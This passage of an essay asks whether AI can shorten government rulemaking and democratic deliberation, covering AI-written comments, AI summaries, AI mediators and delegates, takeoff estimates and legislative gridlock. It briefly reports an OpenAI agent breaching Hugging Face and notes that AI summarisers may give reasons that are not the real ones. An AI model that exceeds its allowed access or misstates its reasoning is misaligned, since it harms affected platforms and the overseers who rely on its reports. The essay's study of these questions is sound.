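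The United Arab Emirates' 70% target leaves open who will read the drafts and how closely.

### When the public uses AI too

People outside government can also use AI to add to what officials must review. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an AI model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. He submitted them through the federal comment website, and they made up more than half of all the comments received. When he asked people to tell the AI comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments. His model was far weaker than the models now available to the public.

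People can submit fake comments in large numbers without AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet rules were fake. Staff can easily group form letters that repeat the same text and count them once. But AI can give each comment its own anecdote and argument, and staff then have to look at every one or use software that groups comments by argument.

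An agency has to find and answer the significant points raised in public comments, though the number of comments alone should not sway a rulemaking, since comments are not votes. A large volume of plausible comments can make it hard to find the one from a brake engineer who has spotted a mistake. It can also waste staff time by raising hundreds of small technical objections that each look worth answering. As AI-written comments multiply, it becomes harder for agencies to avoid using AI to sort them, even if they would rather read everything themselves.

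### Letting AI do the reading

An AI system that can write 100,000 words in 22 minutes can also summarize them in two pages, and another system can check the facts. Both would help the official with the fifty options. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. If 25 of the 500 claims are wrong, it flags about 46 claims and misses two or three of the wrong ones. She can trace the flagged claims in under eight hours, compared with 83 hours for all 500.

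That calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's. Two models trained on similar text may misread a statute in the same way, and the checker would then miss the most serious error. Agencies could reduce the risk by using different models and having lawyers check the main legal claims themselves.

A summary raises a different problem, because somebody has to decide what to leave out. DOGE's criteria for SweetREX included whether a regulation's costs to private parties seem to outweigh its public benefits, and whether it hinders innovation. These are political judgements, and DOGE said it had turned the criteria into more than 8,000 words of instructions to the AI. Whoever wrote those instructions had settled a good deal of policy before any HUD lawyer opened the spreadsheet. The tool also groups public comments by similar arguments, and staff pick the arguments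 that belong in the final rule. If it puts an unusual objection in the wrong group, staff may never see it.

Summaries of this kind also depend on which model an official uses. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, point out that when policymakers ask commercial AI models to score bills, the results vary with the model and the wording of the request, and the values behind them are rarely visible. They think no policy analysis can be free of values, and want the criteria made public so that people can dispute them. An agency could publish its instructions to the AI and run several models to see where the results differ.

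Cheap AI summaries also help outsiders check on the agency. In *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule*, Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi (2026) used four AI models to analyse 592 public comments on HUD's proposal to drop its disparate impact rules, which cover housing practices that hurt some groups more than others, even unintentionally. They work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which has a stake in the outcome, and their paper is subtitled "a groundswell of dissent". HUD might summarise the same comments differently, but a journalist or judge could then start by reading the comments on which the two summaries conflict.

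A defender of AI summaries can reply that ministers have always decided from short briefs written by their staff, and that nobody expects them to read all the underlying material. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court required the official who decides to consider the evidence, but let subordinates sift and analyse it first. Agencies also frequently hire contractors to read and summarise comments, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In its account, agencies largely settle a rule before the comments come in, and firms comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. If so, officials lose less than it seems by relying on an AI summary, because it does the same job a contractor's summary did before.

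This reply is largely right about the person at the top. A minister can answer for a decision she based on a two-page brief if she can call in the people who wrote it and ask what they left out. They have read the material, and their careers suffer if they mislead her. An AI system can also answer questions about the material, often faster and with a link to every comment. But the reason it gives for leaving something out may not be the real one, and it has no career to lose. The agency may not know how the developer trained the model. A post on Notice & Comment argues that agencies and courts need at least that information to judge whether improper factors influenced a rule, and that federal purchasing rules make it hard to get.

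If a minister's staff read only an AI summary of the public comments on a rule, none of them can tell her what the comments said. The rule would still have signatures and written answers to every objection, which the law has long treated as a sign that somebody thought about the problem. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) quotes Tara Aida's warning that these documents no longer show that, now that AI has made reading, summarising and drafting easy. The National Student Legal Defense Network, an advocacy group, has already sued the US Department of Education over a rule, claiming that the department appears to have used AI to review comments and reply to them.

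Agencies do not yet have an agreed standard for reviewing what AI writes. On October 26, 2026, ACUS asked the public for input to a study of how agencies process comments, including their use of algorithmic tools, according to Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026). A sensible minimum would be a named official for each rule who has read the evidence on the points that decide it and can explain them without the AI. That would also limit how many rules an agency could issue. A lawyer who works 1,800 hours a year and spends 90 of them reading a 100,000-word rule and tracing every claim in it can review 20 such rules a year, even if Gemini can draft more.

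## What deliberation is for, and whether AI can shorten it

An agency could exceed 20 rules per lawyer if it stopped requiring anyone to read them. The argument that human steps will hold governments back assumes that this shortcut would reduce legitimacy. That depends on what the people bound by the rules get from the slow steps and whether they could get it sooner.

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two ways a decision can earn acceptance. It can come from the people, usually through elections, or it can solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the European Union, later argued that this leaves out how officials behave between the election and the result: whether they work in the open, listen to those affected, give reasons and answer for mistakes. She calls this "throughput legitimacy". "Process legitimacy" is a clearer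 name here, because the idea is unrelated to how many decisions an office can settle.

The rule on driverless trucks could be legitimate in all these ways. Voters elected the Congress that gave the agency its powers, crashes fall, and the agency answers drivers' objections in public. Schmidt thinks that good results can make up for weak participation, and vice versa, but that a biased or secretive process damages both.

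People who want AI to speed up government mostly justify it by its results. They can argue that if the analysis is sound, the rule will save lives and the public will come to accept it. But drivers have to obey the rule before anyone can count the lives saved, so at first they need another reason to obey it. They may also disagree about what a good result is. A driver who loses his job to a safer truck can accept every figure in the analysis and still object. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which people were more willing to accept decisions that went against them if they thought the process was fair.

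### What the time is for

The 24 months of the truck rule serve several purposes, and AI can speed up some of them much more than others.

Deliberation, the exchange of reasons before a decision, collects knowledge that no analyst has. A driver may know that ice covers the sensors on one mountain pass, and a small haulier may know that its insurer won't cover the new trucks. They already know these things and need only be asked, and an AI interviewer could talk to 10,000 drivers in an evening. But people often realise what they know only when someone else's proposal threatens them. The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) point out in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that political conflict reveals information that would otherwise stay hidden. That suggests at least two rounds, one to ask people and one to let them react to what others said.

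Finding errors also mostly takes attention, as in the 83 hours the official spent tracing claims, but some mistakes show up only once the trucks are on the road.

Those affected also need a chance to object. Most never use it, and when nobody does, the agency loses only the time it waited. The wait should be long enough for the slowest person with a serious objection. A large haulier has lawyers who read the notice on the day it appears, while a man who owns one truck may hear about it from a friend three weeks later. AI could send him a plain summary and help him make his case. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sharoff's argument that public debate favours people who know the right vocabulary, and that AI could help others turn everyday experience into arguments. The truck owner still has to read the summary, talk to people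 he trusts and make up his mind, all around his job. He could probably do that in a few weeks, but not in a day.

Winning consent can take longer because many of the people who give it act for others. The head of a drivers' union can agree to a compromise in an afternoon, but her members haven't heard the arguments that persuaded her. If she signs without asking them, they may reject the deal and replace her. AI could draft the compromise and explain to each member how it would affect his route and pay, but the members would still need to meet and vote.

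Deliberation gives anger time to fade, and faster drafting does not make it fade sooner. Suppose a driverless truck hits a school bus on Monday. An AI system could draft a competent ban by Tuesday, and legislators might pass it in a mood that they later regret. Some constitutions require a wait for this reason. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Legislators could instead act at once and vote again when they are calmer.

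Making someone answerable for a rule takes little time before it is adopted. The agency has to name a responsible official, and that official needs enough hours to understand the rule. The public needs time afterwards to see how the rule worked and vote accordingly, which becomes harder when technology changes faster but elections are held no more often.

Together, these purposes seem to require a lot of attention and some weeks of waiting, but far less than two years. The claim that governments can't drop the human steps is therefore too strong. They could probably drop most of the months when papers wait for somebody to be free, but they would have trouble dropping the weeks when people find out about a decision, calm down and consult each other.

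Governments also run a risk if they keep all the slow steps. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that traditional liberal thinking gives each branch of government its own relation to time. Legislatures make general rules for the future and can take their time, courts judge past events, and the executive deals with the present and has to be quick. As technology, trade and daily life speed up, more problems seem to need an immediate answer, and power shifts to the executive. A slow legislature therefore doesn't necessarily protect deliberation. If it can't act in time, a president or minister will probably act alone, whether or not a statute on emergency powers allows it. It is often fairer to compare hurried deliberation with an executive acting alone than with an unhurried parliament.

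### Whether people can deliberate in days

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland claim that deliberation has a minimum length. They call it "inherently slow" because people have to understand other views, revise their beliefs and find an accommodation. In their view, hurrying it would lose the changes of mind that give deliberation its democratic value. They want AI to make information easier to get, but not to shorten the thinking.

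In 2019 James Fishkin of Stanford University and his colleagues brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for one long weekend to discuss five national issues. The event was a deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, have them talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending. Those who attended moved closer together on policy and became less hostile to the other party.

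So the claim is right about the hours people must spend deliberating, but wrong if it is also meant to cover the months over which those hours are spread. People seem to need a few days of nearly undivided attention to change their minds for good reasons. If a government can arrange those days next month, it gains nothing by spreading them over two years.

Citizens' assemblies show the same gap between hours of meetings and months of elapsed time. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends, or about ten days, on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. A parliamentary committee then took up its recommendations, and voters approved a change to the constitution in May 2018, 18 months after the assembly's first weekend on the subject.

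Some of those months were useful, because the 99 members had heard the experts and each other, while more than three million other voters had not and needed a campaign to think the question over. An assembly can give a government good advice quickly, but when its members change their minds, the public doesn't automatically follow. According to Enríquez and colleagues, assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls have only a few hundred. In-person meetings of this quality therefore reach a tiny share of the people bound by the result.

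Preparation takes time as well. Organisers have to recruit a balanced sample, and people on opposing sides have to agree that the briefing papers are fair. AI could draft the papers in an hour, but both sides would still have to read them and argue over the omissions.

American patients, doctors and experts took 20 years to rewrite the formula that decides who receives a donated kidney, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The old system may have been unfair to older people, among others. After many rounds of comments, the participants settled on a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. They probably needed only a small part of those 20 years to think.

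### What an AI mediator adds

Tessler and several of his co-authors at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had already built a tool to speed up group discussion, which they described in *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from an open exchange of reasons. Sharoff (2026) reports in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023.

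Participants worked in small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted statements the group might share, and a second used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options two at a time, to pick the most promising drafts. The participants then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write new drafts. They voted again, then chose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

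Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators. They also approved more of the revised statements, even after the researchers controlled for the extra time and effort. Groups ended up less divided than at the start. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight. The researchers repeated the study with a demographically representative UK sample, and groups again moved in the same direction on some topics.

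The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. This saves little time in a small group. If a human took five minutes to write each of the two statements, a round that takes 15 minutes with the AI would take 25, so the AI makes the round about 1.7 times as fast. People spend the rest of the round reading, writing and ranking.

The benefit could be much larger in a big group. If 1,000 people each write 100 words, a human mediator needs seven hours to read them before drafting anything. An AI mediator could let many more people take part in the same afternoon, which Tessler and colleagues consider more important than its advantage over human mediators. But participants couldn't read the other 999 opinions in that time, so they would know the others' views only through a statement that an AI wrote. The small-group results don't show whether people would still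 change their minds under those conditions, or accept a statement that went against them.

Other researchers doubt how much agreement such statements represent. Lazar and Manuali suspect that some win support because they are "vague enough to obscure disagreement". The people in these experiments also had little at stake and no reason to bargain hard. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish an AI that finds agreement in what people have already said from one that writes the agreement for them, and they worry that the second kind will replace deliberation. Sharoff describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. The study measured only willingness and did not test what the AI produced.

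### AI that stands in for citizens

If reading and writing are the slow part of deliberation, an obvious shortcut is to have AI do them for citizens too. Each person would have an AI delegate that argues for her views while she is at work, so a government could consult a million delegates overnight.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expect AI to act much faster than human regulators can. In their example, a powerful company uses AI to secure permits for a construction project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. They therefore propose AI representatives that could negotiate limits on the project in real time, on behalf of the people living there.

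They suggest building delegates on people's values, because they don't think predicting preferences is enough. A delegate that extrapolates from old preferences isn't accountable to anyone, and it assumes that people never change their minds. In one method, an AI interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Some start with a fixed answer, such as telling her that the Bible forbids it. When the interviewer asks what matters to them in the choice, they talk about things like her chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm combines their judgements into a map of which values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its outcome were fair, even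 if their own value was not judged the wisest.

That is encouraging, but broad values leave many decisions open. Two residents may both value community and still disagree about whether a new rail line should run past the school or the cemetery. The representative has to choose, and people object to particular choices more than to values. Edelman and colleagues say the structured models of values their proposal rests on are still mostly theoretical. They also do not settle how AI representatives could stay legitimate when they act too fast for people to oversee them.

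The best experimental evidence on AI delegates comes from *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics. On privacy, for example, the choices included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other citizens. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then took their place in a similar discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

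Participants rated their satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when agents represented them and 6.1 with the single AI. They rated the first two about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. This matches the scores on a standard questionnaire about usefulness and ease of use, but on the ten-point scale the agents closed a little over half of the gap.

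All three processes changed people's minds. Participants shifted an average of 15.4 percentage points of their budget after speaking for themselves and 13.9 points after being represented. Part of that shift may only mean that people answer differently the second time, but the small difference between the two averages suggests that people can learn something from a discussion they don't join. They may have learned it by watching, since the researchers asked for ratings while each process was under way. Somebody with an agent in 500 discussions would not watch them all. No participant discussed the budget with another person, and people split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare an agent with a discussion among humans.

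Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people to see what gave an agent influence. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes when that person had told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later also did better, and those running on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence while those on Mistral's model had the least. A citizen's influence could therefore depend on how well she instructs her agent and which company's model she uses, which would be hard to reconcile with an equal vote. In the human study, about 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system.

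The agents could also be too agreeable. In earlier tests, Anthis and colleagues had groups of them write a policy statement instead of dividing a budget. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets so that one priority could gain only if another lost. A government would learn very little from consulting a million delegates that never disagreed.

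*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people leave AI delegates to work alone. On the public website of the same name, agents join discussions for their users, write opinions and rank possible group statements. At the time, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 is the closest possible match. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The interviewed group included only 33 opinions, and people who agree will sometimes write similar ones. Still, the most likely explanation is that the AI model filled in its own view where it knew too little about the user's.

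Users could correct their agents at any time, and the site emailed them each week about an action that looked risky. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied. But the main advantage of these agents is that people don't have to pay attention, and if people rarely check what their agents say, the right to correct them gives weak protection.

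Lazar and Manuali oppose using AI delegates in formal decisions, even if they work well. They admit that politicians often represent voters badly, that AI might do better, and that the experiment is worth running. Their main objection concerns the people on the losing side, who after a majority vote can see the count and understand why they lost. If a language model combined everyone's views, someone who lost couldn't inspect how it weighed them, and another run of the same model might have gone against her neighbour instead. A government could answer part of this by fixing the model's settings and publishing every input so that anyone could repeat the run, but she still wouldn't know why the result came out as it did.

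Lazar and Manuali also think that citizens who stay away from political life lose practice in judgement and the chance to move towards each other after hearing an opponent in person. They would therefore keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help people find information, understand official language and follow public debate. They surveyed the research in mid-2024, so some of their complaints about poor summaries may be out of date, but their points about losers and participation would apply even to a perfect model.

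### A delegate that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a country has a standing assembly of 100 citizens that meets on 20 weekends a year and settles one question each time. During a burst of AI progress, 1,000 questions arrive in a year. In tests, an AI delegate trained on the assembly's past debates predicted 95% of its later decisions. The government considers letting the delegate decide.

An AI delegate that is right 95% of the time would get about 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. If 800 of the questions are easy and it gets all of those right, the 50 mistakes all fall among the 200 hard ones, where its accuracy is 75%. People most need a hearing on those hard questions. The mistakes may also keep affecting the same people. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that AI summaries under-represent minority views, and a delegate with that flaw could be right 95% of the time while always being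 wrong about drivers who own their trucks.

The 95% figure was also measured on old questions. Fast progress brings new kinds of questions, and the only way to learn how well the delegate does on those is to have the assembly decide some of them. If the assembly spent all 20 weekends rechecking a random sample of 20 decisions, it would find about one mistake if the delegate were still 95% accurate. If accuracy had fallen to 85%, or about 150 mistakes a year, the assembly would still have about an 18% chance of finding no more than one.

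Suppose the delegate allows the driverless trucks, as the assembly would have. The outcome is the same, but the drivers have had no hearing, no citizen has had to listen to them before voting against them, and they have nobody to ask for reasons. Few people would accept a prison sentence from a program that predicts jury verdicts with 95% accuracy, even when its prediction was correct.

*The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, found that judges agreed with juries in roughly three quarters of criminal trials, yet many defendants are content to let a judge decide. An advocate of using AI to shorten deliberation would say this shows that people already accept worse substitutes for a jury. But defendants accept a judge because she has heard them, rules in her own name and answers to a higher court, however often a jury would have reached a different verdict.

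A better reply is that the assembly was never going to hear all 1,000 questions. Without the delegate, a minister would decide the other 980 alone or nobody would decide them in time, and the delegate's decisions may be closer to what citizens want than either. The assembly could also vote to set up the delegate, name an official to answer for it and keep the power to dismiss it. Anyone affected could appeal to the assembly. These steps would restore much of what was missing, because the delegate's authority would come from people who had debated whether to use it, and its decisions could be challenged.

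Hearing appeals would take people less time than deciding everything. If people appealed against one decision in 20, the assembly would face 50 hearings a year but could hold only 20. Two more assemblies would raise the capacity to 60, but would require 200 more citizens to give up 20 weekends each. A country of millions could find that many people, although the three assemblies may decide similar appeals differently. Appeals would also reveal the delegate's mistakes better than random checks, as long as the people it wronged noticed and complained.

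This arrangement works for decisions that a later hearing can reverse, such as a licence or a speed limit. It does much less for the people displaced by the construction project in Edelman and colleagues' example. They need the hearing before building starts, because an appeal won't restore their neighbourhood. The delegate could still save the assembly a weekend if nobody objected, but the residents would need just as many weeks to find out about the project and decide whether to fight it.

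## Whether speed is the real obstacle

Residents who take a few weeks to organise are too slow only if building starts before then. The argument that human decisions will hold governments back depends on AI progress making such cases common, because decisions will fall due much earlier. It also depends on slow human steps being the reason governments are late. If they are late because the people in charge disagree, speeding up those steps won't help much.

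### How much sooner decisions might fall due

Chan and colleagues base their case for a sudden acceleration on the returns to research effort, or r. Each advance in AI makes the next one harder to find, but once AI systems do the research, each advance also enlarges the research workforce. The two effects cancel out if r is 1, so progress keeps its pace, while a higher r speeds it up and a lower r slows it down. Their figures for r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, were between 1.2 and 1.9.

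To turn r into dates, Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research and that software quality, A, grows like this:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as software improves, c is a constant, and r is λ/β. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

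This result depends on a small gap between two uncertain numbers. If λ were 1.11 instead of 1.40, r would be 1.1 and the tenfold pace would take about five years. Software would also have to become ten billion times better by then, and physical limits might well stop it first. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the same data are compatible with progress that fades.

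Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues list as frictions scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation, a shortage of data, and processes that take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. The evidence on computing power is mixed. Software advances alone probably can't cause an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody outside the companies has the data to say whether they must. Chan and colleagues think that AI does not yet contribute enough to research to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably close to doing so.

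A sceptic in 2026 could make most of the case from the paper's own supplement. The historical data come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, so the estimates may credit software with gains that came from hardware. Economists have checked the formula against growth of a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues cite Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026) as a reason to doubt that it holds for enormous research workforces. They also say the estimates of r could be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training. An explosion soon after full automation is therefore a serious possibility, but the estimates don't justify forecasting one.

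Faster AI progress also doesn't bring every decision forward by the same amount. Chan and colleagues allow that even superhuman AI may not speed up other technologies much, because experiments and supply chains take time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both accelerate. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. So decisions about dangerous biology, and about whether to train or release the next AI system, could be needed much sooner. Rules on driverless trucks are probably less urgent, because hauliers still have to buy the trucks.

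### When governments are blocked rather than slow

Political scientists have another explanation for late decisions. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before policy can change. In his theory, policy gets harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their views move apart.

Suppose AI rules are ranked from 0, for none, to 10, for the strictest, and current law is at 2. The House of Representatives would most like a 7, the Senate a 5 and the president a 3, and each accepts any law closer to its favourite than current law is. The president accepts anything between 2 and 4, which the House and Senate also prefer to current law, so a modest bill can pass. If the president's favourite is 1 instead, he accepts only laws between 0 and 2, while the House and Senate accept only stricter ones. No bill can then pass, however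 quickly AI drafts it, and another year of talks won't help unless somebody's views change. Adding a veto player, whose agreement is needed to change the law, doesn't always make change harder either. The Senate makes no difference here because its favourite lies between the other two.

A crisis can end gridlock by making current law worse for everyone. If an emergency moves the effect of doing nothing from 2 down to −5, a president whose ideal outcome is 1 will accept anything up to 7. The CARES Act, a pandemic rescue package of about $2 trillion, fits this pattern. Senate Republicans introduced it on March 19, 2020, and President Trump signed it on March 27. Senate Democrats blocked it twice while they bargained over its terms, and then the Senate passed it 96 to 0. In the House, Thomas Massie wanted a recorded vote, so members had to return to Washington to form a quorum before they could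 pass it by voice.

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on the same day, March 19. The House of Commons took it through all its stages on March 23, and it became law on March 25. The hurry led to mistakes. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed its first cases that May, it found that all 44 charges under the Act were wrong.

These laws show that two very different legislatures can act in about a week when almost everyone wants to. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* also contrasts Congress's inertia on AI with its quick action on Covid and on the banks in 2008. But agreement is harder to reach on AI rules, which mostly impose costs, than on a rescue package, which hands out money. The pandemic was also visibly killing people, so few people in Congress had to trust a forecast.

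### What Congress did about AI in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight of AI. Three days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Johnson argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote and pointed to the tight timeline.

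The calendar was a constraint, but congressional leaders set much of it. The House was about to leave until after the November elections, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that a group of Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until it passed safeguards. Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they expected to control one or both chambers in January, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

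Congress had plenty of draft AI bills. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four months later the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

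Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, told AP that several AI bills had enough support and called the problem "very much a leadership issue". If he was right, the decisive veto player was Johnson, who as Speaker largely decides what gets a vote. The House held no vote that would have tested Beyer's claim, and Roll Call judged that no bill had a critical mass of support. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, favoured guardrails for the most advanced models. But his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was still unpublished, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach.

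The Senate's fast route gives more people a veto. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to offer his own kill-switch measure within days, but it needed every senator's support to advance, so any one of them could have stopped it. Nonbinding action was easier, and Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits before the end of September.

Much of the dispute is about preemption, or letting federal law override state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with the broadest scope. It covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would stop states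 from adding their own obligations in those areas. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

States have blocked bills too. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah House committee approved an AI transparency bill without dissent, but the bill went no further after the White House wrote to the state Senate that it was "unfixable". Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. He opposes a three-year federal ban on state AI rules because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His argument is based on speed,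 but it is about who should hold the veto.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoes a bill, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer, co-written by Obernolte, before they lose their majority on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

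As of December 4, 2026, lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas belong in a final law, on preemption, or on whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Proposals ranged from reporting rules to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. But Congress could move on AI where its members agreed and had a bill that was going to pass anyway. A scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and China broke in late October, and within about a month the leaders of both parties in the House had backed adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

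### Why the EU's AI Act took so long

The European Union's AI Act is a mixed case, because its legislators mostly wanted a law. It entered into force about 40 months after the April 2021 proposal. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, spent the first 26 of those months settling their own positions. The Parliament took until December 2021 to decide which committees would lead. The two institutions then negotiated for six months, and the last eight went to legal checks, translation, final votes and publication.

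Reading took up very little of the 40 months, since the proposal was only about a hundred pages long. Up to 32 of those months went to reaching agreement, within each institution and then between them, though part of that time was spent waiting for meetings. AI could probably shorten the last eight months, which were largely clerical.

The technology changed while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a week before the Council agreed a position that left most of the details on such models for later. The Parliament added duties for their developers in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and preferred codes of conduct, and the negotiators reached a compromise only in December. A faster process might have produced a law in 2022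 that left these models out, and legislators would then have had to reopen it.

The law's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were delayed for a different reason. Companies need technical standards to show that they comply, and the two European standards bodies asked to deliver them missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The shorter postponement adds 16 months, more than twice as long as the two institutions spent bargaining with each other. *Governing rapid technological change* points to a political cause as well, describing the amendments as a response to geopolitical competition. The 29 experts it surveyed in mid-2024 broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on implementation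 and enforcement than on technical details.

### Older versions of the problem

In a 2011 book, the American law professor Gary Marchant described a "pacing problem", the widening gap between new technologies and the laws meant to govern them. He attributed it to laws that stay fixed while technology changes, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower. His remedies include more flexible rules and expiry dates that force legislators to review existing laws.

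David Collingridge described a different difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can still change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it is expensive.

The newer claim differs from both in assuming that governments have all the analysis they could want. Better expertise at agencies could shrink Marchant's gap, and foreseeing the harm would ease Collingridge's dilemma. But if human steps are the limit, governments could know what to do and still act too late. Suppose governments normally have three years between the first good evidence of harm and the point where change becomes too expensive. At ten times the pace, that window lasts less than four months, while the driverless-truck rule takes 8.6 months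 even with AI speeding up its human steps. Part of Collingridge's problem would also remain, because some harms show up only once people use a technology, however good the analysis.

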